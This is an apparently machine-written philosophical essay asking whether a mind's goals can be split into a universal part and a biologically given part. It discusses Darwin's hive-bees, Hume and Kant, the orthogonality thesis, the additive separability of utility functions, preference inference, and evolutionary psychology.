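# Can a mind's goals be divided into a universal part and a part given by its biology?

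## The question and what it assumes

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about where a mind's values come from, but a common answer divides a person's goals into two parts. The universal part consists of goals that any mind of a suitably broad kind would share, and fairness and the relief of suffering are often suggested as examples. The biological part consists of goals she has because of how her ancestors evolved, and a being with a different ancestry would have different ones. If this division holds, beings with very different histories share some values they can appeal to when they argue about morality. If it fails, human morality may have no universal part, or its parts may depend on each other too closely for anyone to separate a universal part from the rest.

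### Darwin's hive-bees

Charles Darwin gave the classic test case in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, but that this conscience need not resemble ours. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill drones, and queens kill their daughter-queens. Darwin attributed both habits to natural selection because the killing served the community.

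Darwin thought that what such beings would still share with humans was mainly the process that produces a conscience. A social animal enjoys the company of its fellows and feels some sympathy for them. This social instinct is always present, whereas an impulse like hunger is strong for a while and then hard to recall vividly. If the animal becomes clever enough to look back on its past actions, it remembers acting on a passing impulse against the social instinct. That instinct is still present and unsatisfied, so the animal feels something like remorse. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them. This process doesn't determine what the social instinct favours, so a thoughtful bee could feel remorse for having spared her brother. Darwin compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire widely different things.

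Darwin's text is less clear about whether the bees would share anything beyond the machinery. Later in the book he claimed that the social instincts, helped by intellect and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule", which the bees do not obviously follow when they kill their brothers. In the second edition, of 1874, Darwin replied to two critics. The writer Frances Cobbe had complained that his bees reversed the principles of social duty. He answered that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community, which suggests a common aim behind the different duties. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population, which implies that better thinking would bring the bees closer to human morality. Darwin doubted this, and pointed out that many human societies had controlled their populations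 by killing infant girls.

Darwin's example has a flaw that matters for the division. Lillehammer observes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* (2010) that Darwin never says whether the relevant difference lies inside the individual or in its surroundings. To isolate what biology contributes, the example has to be about bees that had become as clever as humans, because humans who grew up in a hive would have a strange upbringing but still have human ancestry.

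Upbringing is also a problem for any account that gives goals only two sources. In *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, Ayala distinguishes the capacity to judge actions right or wrong, which he considers a necessary attribute of human nature, from the norms people accept, which he attributes to cultural evolution. Someone who would rather go hungry than eat pork did not inherit that priority in her genes, and few people think all minds share it. So subtracting the universal part from a person's goals leaves a mixture of biology and culture.

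### Ends, means and priorities

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an everyday example of how goals depend on one another in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry* of 1751. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but if asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Exercise is here an instrumental goal, which he wants because it helps him get something else, while avoiding pain is a terminal goal, which he wants for its own sake. Hume argued that no such chain of reasons can go on forever.

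The same man might also want health because his trade requires it, the trade because it brings in money, and money because it buys pleasure. One instrumental goal can therefore serve several terminal ones. A person can also want health partly for itself.

An agent's goal system is everything that determines which outcomes it prefers, including the priorities among its goals. Two people can have the same terminal goals but different goal systems because they rank those goals differently. For example, both may want to avoid pain and enjoy pleasure, but one takes a well-paid job that ruins his back and the other refuses it. Shared conduct is also weak evidence of shared terminal goals. According to Darwin, seals post sentinels, as armies do, but keeping watch is compatible with almost any view of what is worth guarding.

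### Four senses of "universal"

People who call a value universal may have any of these claims in mind:

- All humans hold it.
- All evolved social species hold it, or would if they were intelligent enough to have values.
- All rational agents hold it, whatever their origin.
- It binds all agents, whether or not they hold it.

The claim that all humans care for their own children is close to true. Taken literally, though, a single indifferent parent refutes it, and the infanticide that Darwin cited shows that other pressures can override such care. The defensible version is that this care is species-typical, meaning that nearly all normally developing members of the species have it.

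Among evolved social species the claim is weaker. Darwin thought that parental and filial affection lay at the base of the social instincts, and he found parental affection, or something that replaces it, even in starfish and spiders. He also noted that in some groups of animals, such as the earwigs, only a few members have it. Bees are highly social, but a queen bee kills her fertile daughters, which is a direct counterexample. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, says only that it would not be hugely surprising if an intelligent alien wanted to protect its offspring. That is a reasonable guess about how evolution tends to go, and it allows for exceptions such as bees.

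The claim almost certainly fails when extended to all rational agents, at least if "rational" means good at reaching one's goals. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only fundamental goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. Such a machine could plan very well without caring about any offspring.

The claim that care for children binds every agent is different, because even a survey of every mind couldn't settle it. Every agent might love its children and still violate no requirement if it stopped. The queen bee might also have a duty that no bee has ever recognised. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whom Lillehammer quotes, raises this question about Darwin's bee-creatures when he asks whether their fratricide would be *irrational*. Darwin's natural history explains why the bees would approve of the fratricide, but it doesn't settle whether it would be irrational.

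Much confusion comes from treating these claims as interchangeable, usually by moving from "all humans hold it" to "it binds everyone". Any statement about the shared part of a goal system therefore has to specify which minds supposedly share it and distinguish what those minds want from what they ought to want.

### What "arbitrary" implies

Defenders of the division often describe the biologically given part as arbitrary. The word is useful if it means only that a value could have been otherwise without any error of fact or reasoning. Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) gives a test for such errors. A passion is unreasonable, according to Hume, only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads the agent to choose means that will not achieve the end. A man's terror of a burglar in an empty house is therefore unreasonable. A mother who loves her own child more than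 other people's children makes neither error, and nor does a being who lacks that preference, so her love is arbitrary in this narrow sense. Hume even held that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

Her love may still matter more to her than all her other goals. It is also not random, since there were causes for selection to work with, as there were with the drones. Learning that she could have wanted something else gives her no reason to stop wanting this, unless another of her goals provides one, and that goal may be arbitrary too.

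It is harder to say whether the discovery should reduce her confidence in her *moral beliefs*. Cobbe thought it must. If conscience came from natural selection, she wrote, it was a "provincial prejudice" at which better-informed residents of Mars would smile. Sidgwick replied that every human faculty, including the one that does mathematics, is the outcome of a long development, so Cobbe's reasoning would discredit them all. Lillehammer rightly finds this reply too hasty. The worry is that the content of moral beliefs could easily have been very different, as the bees illustrate, and elementary arithmetic does not seem to vary with ancestry in that way. His own answer is that people can test their moral beliefs against one another and against what they learn about the origins of those beliefs. They will discard some, but a contingent origin does not discredit them all. He rejects as a false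 dilemma the claim that values must come either from a perfect creator or from a mindless generator of "rationally arbitrary" prejudice.

This is a good defence of human confidence in human values, but it gives less support to the idea that a mind's goals have a universal part. Lillehammer claims that the surviving beliefs may be objective and inescapable "at least for beings like us", a phrase that excludes the bees.

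### Whether reason sets any ends

How much of a goal system is arbitrary depends on what counts as an error of reasoning, and Hume and Immanuel Kant give opposed answers. For Hume, we use reason to discover facts and find means, but our ends come from sentiment, whose standard arises from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". On this view, a clever bee who approves of killing her brothers may have made no mistake that argument could correct. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), held that a moral law must carry absolute necessity. He wrote that the precept against lying "is not valid for men alone" but binds all rational beings, so its basis must lie in pure reason, not human nature. If Kant's argument for that law succeeds, the bee is subject to it as soon as she can reason, whatever her instincts favour.

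The modern form of the Humean view is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom proposed for artificial minds. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, "final" being his word for terminal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He adds that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complex motives, and that an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decision-making. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, and implies nothing about which goals are likely or easy to build.

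Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong goes further and concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to function with, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. His main argument is that anyone who denies this must accept a strong conclusion, that for some goal no effective agent is possible, so even a rich and strongly motivated human society could not achieve it. The example of the society proves slightly less than Armstrong wants, because a society might pursue a strange goal under threat, which would make the goal instrumental rather than final. He argues more directly from design that some possible agents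 work by maximising whatever measure of success their makers install, and that their competence does not depend on the measure chosen.

The thesis undermines less of the division than its reputation suggests. It counts against the claim that all intelligent agents share some terminal goal. It doesn't address what evolved species want, and Bostrom thinks an alien from an intelligent social species might well resent free-riders and care about its reputation. The thesis also leaves open whether some value binds everyone. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that the man could still be an excellent planner. A Kantian can likewise accept that a brilliant planner may want anything at all,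 while insisting that some of the things it could want are contrary to reason.

### What a defender of the division must show

The division rests on three claims, and an argument for one of them does not establish the others.

The question assumes that the two parts can be separated. For example, it must be possible in principle to remove love of kin from a human's goals and leave concern for fairness working as before. Darwin's account gives some reason to doubt this, since he thought that pleasure in others' company was probably an extension of parental or filial affection. If concern for strangers grew out of love for children, the supposedly universal value may still be shaped by the biological one, although a common origin does not prove that the two remain entangled.

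The defender must also name a class of minds that share a terminal goal, or at least rank some outcomes above others in the same way. The conscience that Darwin attributed to his hypothetical bees would not be enough, because a capacity for remorse is not a preference for any outcome, and two beings with the same capacity may feel remorse about opposite acts.

Finally, the shared part must still guide agents' choices as they reflect and gain power. A human and a clever bee might both prefer less suffering, other things being equal. But if the bee ranks that preference far below the good order of the hive, the two will agree only when the order of the hive is not at stake. Longer reflection might lead her to rank the preference higher, as Sidgwick expected, or to abandon it. And if she came to control much more than a hive, she could impose that order on others she previously had to leave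 alone.

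## What it takes to divide a goal system into parts

Anyone can divide a goal system in two if the parts need not mean anything. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Pick any other function C over the same outcomes, and

U = C + (U − C).

Suppose a mother assigns 10 to a future in which her daughter thrives and 0 to one in which she does not. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine assigns them 0 and 7, because more of its hardware survives in the second. The mother's utilities, (10, 0), then equal the machine's, (0, 7), plus a remainder of (10, −7), so the machine's goal counts as part of hers. But the remainder contains a dislike of calculating pi that exactly cancels that goal, and neither plays any part in her life. The same subtraction works even if the supposedly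 shared part, C, is the reverse of her own utilities, U. With C = −U, her goals are those of someone who wants the exact opposite, plus twice her own.

For a division to be informative, the remainder must also do more than cancel C, and the division must not change when we represent the same preferences with different numbers. The second condition alone rules out the most natural way of finding what two agents share.

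### Overlap depends on the choice of numbers

Ann and Ben live in a village that can afford a well, a school or neither.

| | Well | School | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben, multiplied by 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Lower of Ann's numbers and Ben's new ones | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If we count the lower of Ann's and Ben's numbers for each outcome as shared, which seems reasonable, the split depends on how we scale their numbers. With the original numbers, the shared part is (2, 2, 0), which leaves Ann with an extra 2 for the well and Ben with an extra 2 for the school. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 doesn't change his choices, but the shared part becomes (4, 2, 0), which is all of Ann's goals and leaves her with none of her own. If we multiply Ann's numbers by 3 instead, the shared part becomes all of Ben's goals.

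We cannot tell from Ben's choices which of his two rows is right, because utilities of this kind get their meaning from choices between gambles. Ann's numbers mean that she is indifferent between the school for certain and a coin toss between the well and nothing, since the toss has an expected utility of 2. If we triple her numbers, the toss and the school are both worth 6. If we instead add 5 to each of the original numbers, both are worth 7. In general, replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns the expected utility E of every gamble into aE + b, so the gambles stay in the same order. Only changes of this kind, called positive affine transformations, preserve the order of all gambles. If we square Ann's numbers, for instance, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but the toss is now worth 8 and the school only 4, so we have described someone more willing to gamble.

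Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this looseness unproblematic because rescaling an agent's numbers does not change its preference order. That is right for a single agent, but the looseness becomes a problem when someone subtracts one agent's numbers from another's.

If we fix the scale by convention, for example by setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, the overlap depends on which outcomes we include. With the original three outcomes, the overlap between Ann and Ben is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Suppose we add a fourth, a railway, which Ben values at 40 on his original scale and Ann at 0. Rescaling shrinks Ben's values for the first three outcomes to (0.05, 0.1, 0), and these become the overlap. The shared part is now much smaller and favours the school, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed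 their view of wells and schools.

Some facts remain true under any rescaling. For example, Ann and Ben both prefer the well to nothing, and the school to nothing. So a defender of the division can safely say that the members of a class agree on certain rankings. But agreed rankings are less than a component of their goals, because they give no number to subtract, and because two agents may agree on a ranking for different reasons, as Darwin's seals and armies do about sentinels.

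### When goals add up

A better candidate for a division starts from the outcomes. We can describe a future by its aspects, such as how fairly people share its goods, how much suffering it contains and how well the agent's kin are doing. A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on a different aspect:

U = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

If a human's utility function had this form, one could remove the term for kin without changing how the remaining terms rank outcomes. A term can also cover a group of aspects. Boyd's lecture notes *Homotheticity and Separability* (2022) give the example x₃ + √(x₁x₂x₄), where x₃ is separate from the other three aspects, which depend on one another. So the defender only needs to separate the universal group from the biological group, and the goals within each group can depend on one another in any way.

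We can't observe the terms of a person's utility function directly, but we can ask about her choices. A group of aspects is preferentially independent if her ranking of options that differ only in those aspects doesn't depend on how the other aspects are fixed. A juror who wants a fair verdict for a stranger but a lenient one for her brother fails this test, because her ranking of verdicts depends on kinship. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) that if at least three aspects matter to an agent, every group of aspects is preferentially independent of the others, and her preferences have no sudden jumps, then an additively separable function represents her ranking. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This removes the scale problem within a single mind, because rescaling one term requires rescaling all of them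 by the same factor, so the weight of kin relative to fairness is meaningful. It doesn't solve the problem of comparing scales between two minds.

The requirement of three aspects matters here because a division into universal and biological goals has only two. Consider the function x + y + xy², where x and y are positive. More of x is always better whatever the value of y, and more of y is always better whatever the value of x, so each is preferentially independent of the other. Yet no order-preserving rescaling of the function's values turns it into a sum of one term that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. A defender of the division therefore has to show more than that people's universal and biological goals are preferentially independent of each other. She must either split the goals more finely and test all the groups of aspects, or show that the two parts pass a stricter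 test that Boyd gives for the two-aspect case, which concerns the rate at which the agent would trade one aspect for the other.

### Goals that multiply

A woman might value knowledge and company, but only together. A discovery she can't tell anyone about is worthless to her, and so is company with nothing to talk about. Her utility is u = xy, where x is the amount of knowledge and y the amount of company. Even if her interest in knowledge is universal and she has a taste for company because her ancestors lived in groups, we can't subtract the company and keep a love of knowledge, because when y is zero she doesn't care how much she knows. Boredom may play a similar part in human goals, since it affects how much a repeated pleasure is worth.

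There is a standard trick for turning products into sums. The logarithm of xy is ln x + ln y, and because logarithms rise whenever their argument rises, the new function ranks all certain outcomes exactly as the old one did. As long as nothing is uncertain, then, she does have an additively separable utility function. But consider two coin tosses, with amounts of 1 or 3 for each good:

- The matched toss gives her either 3 of both goods or 1 of both.
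- The mixed toss gives her either 3 of knowledge and 1 of company, or 1 of knowledge and 3 of company.

Each toss offers the same even chance of much or little knowledge and the same even chance of much or little company. An agent whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between the tosses, because her expected utility depends only on those separate chances. The woman prefers the matched toss, which is worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5 to her, to the mixed toss, which is worth 3. An agent with the logarithmic utilities values both tosses at ln 3. The logarithmic utilities therefore describe a different agent, who ranks certain outcomes as the woman does but ranks gambles differently. The logarithm is also undefined at zero, where the dependence between the woman's two goals is clearest.

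Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) therefore treats additive utility for certain outcomes and for risky ones as separate problems, with separate conditions. The woman prefers the matched toss because of how she values knowledge and company in combination, not because she likes gambling in general. So it seems hard to defend the logarithmic version by saying that an attitude to risk isn't a goal and that this version therefore captures everything she wants.

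Her goals can still be partly separated. Her preferences among gambles on knowledge are the same at any fixed amount of company above zero, so an observer could learn them without knowing how much company she has. But he would need to know that amount to learn how much of some third good, such as food, she would give up for knowledge, because the trade-off depends on it.

### What behaviour leaves open

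So far the agent's utility function has been given. In practice an observer has to work it out from behaviour, and it is doubtful that evolved agents have a single one. Armstrong and Mindermann studied an easier version of this problem, in which the observer knows the environment and the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain the policy with a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. A pair of R and p fits if p(R) is the person's policy.

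For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Watching a person for longer doesn't help identify their reward function, because the observer can already predict everything the person does.

Odd pairs of goals and planning methods can fit the same behavior, as with Hume's man who exercises for his health. He may want health and plan tolerably well. He may want only to do whatever he is doing at each moment, which would make him perfectly rational. He may want nothing and simply behave. Or he may want to be ill and always pick the worst means to that end.

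Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a very short program can turn the policy into the explanation that the man wants only to do what he does, or the one that he wants nothing, so these absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that he longs to be ill is about as simple as the sensible one, that he wants health and plans tolerably well, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a few symbols. These comparisons assume a programming language that can state such operations briefly.

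Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is *more* complex than the ones on which he wants nothing or wants only to do what he does. They argue that a sensible account must include a great deal of detail about human error. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't claim to have proved the conjecture, and the difficulty doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were as simple as any other, its mirror image would be about equally simple, so we could not use simplicity to tell whether the man wants to be well or ill.

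Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about separating goals from reasoning. They do not discuss separating shared goals from biologically given ones, so applying the theorem to that question is an inference. There are two reasons for making it.

A more direct reason is that anyone who compares the goals of two species must first attribute goals to each. When one of Darwin's clever bees kills her brothers, she may want the good of the hive and have correctly calculated that killing them serves it, or she may want them dead for its own sake. In the first case she might share a concern for the common good with humans, while in the second she might share nothing relevant with them. The observer's conclusion will depend on what he assumed about how bees reason.

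The other reason is that the same argument works one level up. Suppose the observer knows the agent's utility function U completely and wants to write it as S + B, a shared part plus a biological part. Any S fits if we set B = U − S, which is the trivial division again. Choosing the simplest division doesn't help here either. The claim that nothing is shared (S = 0, B = U) and the claim that everything is shared (S = U, B = 0) are both about as short to state as U, and no division can be much shorter, since its parts must add up to U. Mirror images also return, because if S and B fit, so do −S and B + 2S, which take hardly any longer to state.

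The parallel has a limit, because a shared part must appear in many minds, and the observer may study as many as he likes. Studying more minds helps only if there is some restriction on what a remainder may be, since otherwise each new mind can have its own. Additive separability is one such restriction. If an agent's utility function is a sum of one term for fairness and suffering and another for kin, then her preferences determine both terms, apart from a constant and a common scale. Her choices could also refute separability, unlike the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer must bring with him. But her choices don't show which aspects belong on the universal side, so the observer still has to say which do, and why.

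People constantly attribute motives to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation. If so, these assumptions may be typical of our species, and a clever bee that studied human behavior might sort human goals differently than we do.

### Whether values are separate from beliefs

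The attempts above all assume that an agent's values are distinct from its beliefs. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) denies that minds in general divide so neatly. She rejects both a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the difficulty of the goal itself would suggest, and the opposite view, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. She argues that agents have "oblique" parts, which change with intelligence but do not converge completely. On her account, agents therefore do not tend to divide into a value-like part that intelligence leaves unchanged and a belief-like part on which all intelligent agents converge.

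One of Taylor's arguments is that a difference in beliefs can have the same effect on choices as a difference in values. A farmer thinks that a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. Rice is worth 6 to him in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while millet is worth nothing in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. His expected utilities are 3 for rice and 2 for millet. His neighbour thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one, but cares half as much about anything that happens in a wet year. Her expected utilities are 2 for rice and 4/3 for millet. The ratio is the same as his, and would be for any pair of crops, so the two will always make the same choices. Unlike the man who longed to be ill, both maximise expected utility without error, yet we still can't tell from their choices what they believe and what they value. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, since someone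 could hold that values and a certain portion of beliefs are both unaffected by intelligence.

Taylor's argument from changing pictures of the world is more relevant to goals given by biology. A goal has to be about something, and what an agent takes to exist changes as it learns. Evolution gave humans wants about things like food and social acceptance, which do not appear in modern physics. To keep an old want, the agent must translate it into the terms of its new picture. This would be easy if the new picture only added detail to the old one, but Taylor points out that major changes in physics did more than that. Some distortion is therefore unavoidable, and an agent that tries to minimise it needs a way to measure it. She thinks the choice of measure is more a matter of preference than of rationality. So any part of human values that is immune to reflection may apply only to the world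 as our ancestors pictured it.

She adds that human brains are too messy to keep values in a separate, sealed-off part. People revise what they want partly by talking about it. They can also switch from calling altruism a means to calling it an end without changing their behavior much.

Taylor says her case isn't mathematically rigorous, and one reader replied that failing to find a satisfactory method of translation is very weak evidence that none exists. That seems right, but her argument does make it risky to assume that a person's terminal goals stay fixed while everything else improves. It is less damaging to the idea of a shared part than it first appears. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, which is nearly complete convergence, though she admits she isn't sure what the number measures. Another commenter guessed sixty. If three degrees were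 close to the truth, highly intelligent minds would have a great deal in common. But what they shared would be a result of thinking, and nobody could find it by dividing up the goals of a mind that hadn't yet done that thinking.

### Values that explain other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks that human values are more orderly than they look. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he notes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet is highly confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health, rather than from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions, which he has never seen.

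In his account the value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is whatever value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to what the agent can expect from some further outcome xᵢ. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The vaccination is then worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she were already immune it would be worth nothing. An ordinary utility function records that she values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values one because of the other. An observer who relied on it might conclude that Miriam simply likes vaccinations, which resembles the mistake of thinking that Hume's man wants only to exercise.

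This helps the case for the division. Much of the apparent tangle in human goals may be among instrumental values, which follow from the agent's beliefs and a smaller number of r terms. A mind from a place without scorpions could share the cousin's concern for bodily safety. Only the r terms would then need to be divided. But the formula takes these terms as given, and it doesn't show which of them other minds share or whether they are independent of one another. As written, it also adds up the effects on each further outcome separately, so it would give the wrong value for an agent for whom the values of knowledge and company multiply, unless "knowledge with company" were included as a separate outcome.

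It also shows why subtracting a biological goal changes more than that one goal. If we took away the cousin's concern for bodily safety, the cousin would also value vaccines, seat belts and scorpion-free bedrooms less.

### Dividing goals by their causes

The best reply to these difficulties is that the defender needs only a causal division, not an algebraic one. The biologically given part of a goal system is the part an agent has because of how its ancestors evolved, so we can ask what would remain if they had evolved differently.

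A rectangle shows why this may succeed where subtraction fails. We can't divide its area into an amount from its width and an amount from its height, because the two multiply, but we can work out what the area would have been if the width had been half as great. Similarly, we can't separate out an amount of the woman's utility, u = xy, that comes from her love of knowledge. But suppose that if her ancestors had been solitary, she would have wanted knowledge whether or not she had company, so that her utility would have been x. With either utility, she prefers more knowledge to less whenever she has any company, and she never prefers less. That preference is common to the two ancestries, although no term in a sum corresponds to it.

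De Font-Reaulx calculates what an outcome contributes by imagining someone *bringing it about*, which differs from learning that it has occurred. If we learn that Miriam has had a vaccination, we can infer that she may be a cautious person who also wears a seat belt. We can't infer this if a doctor vaccinated her under orders. He applies this distinction only to an agent's expectations about the world, but extending it to ancestry makes our question more exact. We should imagine changing the ancestry while holding the rest as steady as possible, rather than just comparing humans with bees, which also differ from us in upbringing and surroundings. Darwin's example needs this correction in light of Lillehammer's criticism.

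A causal division identifies which preferences persist when ancestry varies, but not how large a share of the goal system they make up, which people expect an algebraic division to show. It therefore gives no meaning to the claim that human values are "mostly" universal. Its result also depends on which alternative ancestries we consider. A great deal will probably persist if we vary ours only as far as other apes, but much less will if we include hive-bees. The defender must therefore name the range of ancestries, just as she had to name the class of minds. Since nobody can rerun evolution, the evidence has to come from comparing existing species, which again requires assumptions about how each of them reasons.

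Removing a goal from a living person is also different from changing her ancestry so that the goal never evolved. If concern for strangers grew out of love for children, a lineage without that love might never have developed the concern, but an adult who lost all feeling for her family might still pity strangers. A defender of the division who hopes to keep the universal part and discard the rest should therefore consider the adult, even though the lineage is the relevant case for explaining where values came from.

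The causal test also shows that a want can be both shared and biologically given. Natural selection might produce a dislike of being cheated, for example, in every lineage of intelligent social animals. Swapping one such ancestry for another would leave the dislike in place, so it counts as shared among evolved social species. Each species would still have it because of how its ancestors evolved.

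## What evolution gave humans to want

Most people like sugar. Their ancestors lived where it was scarce and came mainly in ripe fruit, so those who sought out sweet food got more energy and tended to leave more descendants. A woman who eats chocolate today has inherited this liking, but she wants the taste itself. If she learns that sweets are ruining her teeth, she may eat fewer but will still like them.

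Many biologically given wants can persist when they no longer serve their evolutionary function. Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, explain why in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). Selection shaped an organism's genes in earlier generations, under conditions that may since have changed. The organism inherits adaptations, mechanisms that spread because they helped its ancestors, or its ancestors' relatives, to reproduce. These mechanisms operate whatever their effect today, and they still help the organism reproduce only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors.

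Some adaptations make an animal pursue a goal. A thirsty animal searches until it finds water and stops when it has drunk enough. Its goal is water, and Tooby and Cosmides warn against inferring that an animal is trying to spread its genes from the fact that selection favours whatever spreads them. It makes sense to say that a chess program is trying to win, even though it just executes instructions, but people differ from the program because their behaviour doesn't adjust to serve reproduction when conditions change. Very few women give up sugar once it harms them, avoid contraception and donate as many eggs as clinics will take, as they would if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible.

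Evolved species share a history of selection for reproduction, but they don't all have reproduction as a terminal goal, so it can't be the universal part of a mind's goals. Selection for reproduction can produce opposite wants in different species. The smell of excrement, for example, repels humans but attracts dung flies.

### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

Evolutionary psychologists expect people everywhere to have much the same inherited machinery. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) derives this expectation from how sexual reproduction works.

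Their argument starts from the complexity of mental tasks. Recognising an object feels effortless, but programmers who tried to write procedures for such tasks needed elaborate instructions even to move half a dozen blocks around. The parts of a complex mechanism also depend on one another. A car engine still runs if its radiator hose is a different colour, but it stops if someone replaces a working part with one of a very different design.

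Such a mechanism takes many genes to build. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that a complex organ takes hundreds or thousands, and they expect the same of mental mechanisms. Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes, because each child receives a random half of each parent's. If each gene for a complex mechanism were present in only some people, hardly anyone would have the complete set.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, illustrates this with a mechanism that needs six genes, each of which a tenth of the population has. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even she would probably not pass the mechanism on. If she has one copy of each gene and her partner has none, a child gets all six with a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The same calculation shows how common the genes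 must be before most people have a working mechanism:

| Share of people who have each gene | Share with all 6 genes | Share with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | practically nobody |
| 90% | 53% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

A complex mechanism can evolve if its genes spread one at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to someone who has gene A. B gives little advantage while A is rare, but once nearly everyone has A, B can spread too, and then so can a gene that depends on both. The result is a mechanism that almost every member of the species has.

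A universal trait can be genetic without being heritable, though people often take "genetic" to mean "heritable". Heritability measures how much of the difference between individuals comes from differences in their genes. Genes specify that humans have two legs, but the number of legs has a heritability of about zero because almost everyone is born with two. Selection tends to reduce heritable variation by making the better variant universal. Tooby and Cosmides therefore think that a highly heritable trait is usually not an adaptation.

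They also have to explain why people's genes differ so much, which they attribute to disease. Microbes evolve much faster than their hosts, so a microbe adapted to a parent's body chemistry would threaten genetically identical children. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new chemistry. They compare people to houses that share a floor plan but are built of wood, brick or stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the brick one next door.

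Sex differences are an obvious exception to the uniformity, but not to the rule about genes. Men carry nearly all the genes for building a uterus, and a genetic switch determines which programme of development runs. In other species the switch is environmental. Temperature determines the sex of alligators, and diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. Darwin's hive-bees fit this pattern, since queens and workers have the same kinds of genes but very different duties. So even if the argument succeeds, a universal genetic design does not guarantee universal wants.

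### Differences in degree and kind

Yudkowsky concludes that humans "must all be very nearly clones", and that Einstein's brain had nearly the same design as anyone else's. He cites as support the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. But he warns that this sameness misleads people about other minds. Humans have only dealt with other humans, so they take joy and anger for granted, and screenwriters give angry robots human facial expressions. If he is right, people will tend to overestimate how much of their own goal system is common to minds in general.

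One objection is that people's personalities differ, and that some of the differences are heritable. Tooby and Cosmides reply that these are mostly differences in degree. Everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, for example, while genes set the threshold lower in some people and give them a "shorter fuse". One of Yudkowsky's readers thought this made the claim of unity almost empty. Everyone may have the capacity for pity, but people feel very different amounts of it, and some psychopaths seem to feel none.

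The reader exaggerates, since the claim of unity does rule out people with complex emotions that nobody else has. But differences in degree still affect people's priorities, and the argument from recombination hardly applies to these differences, because a single gene can change how strong a motive is.

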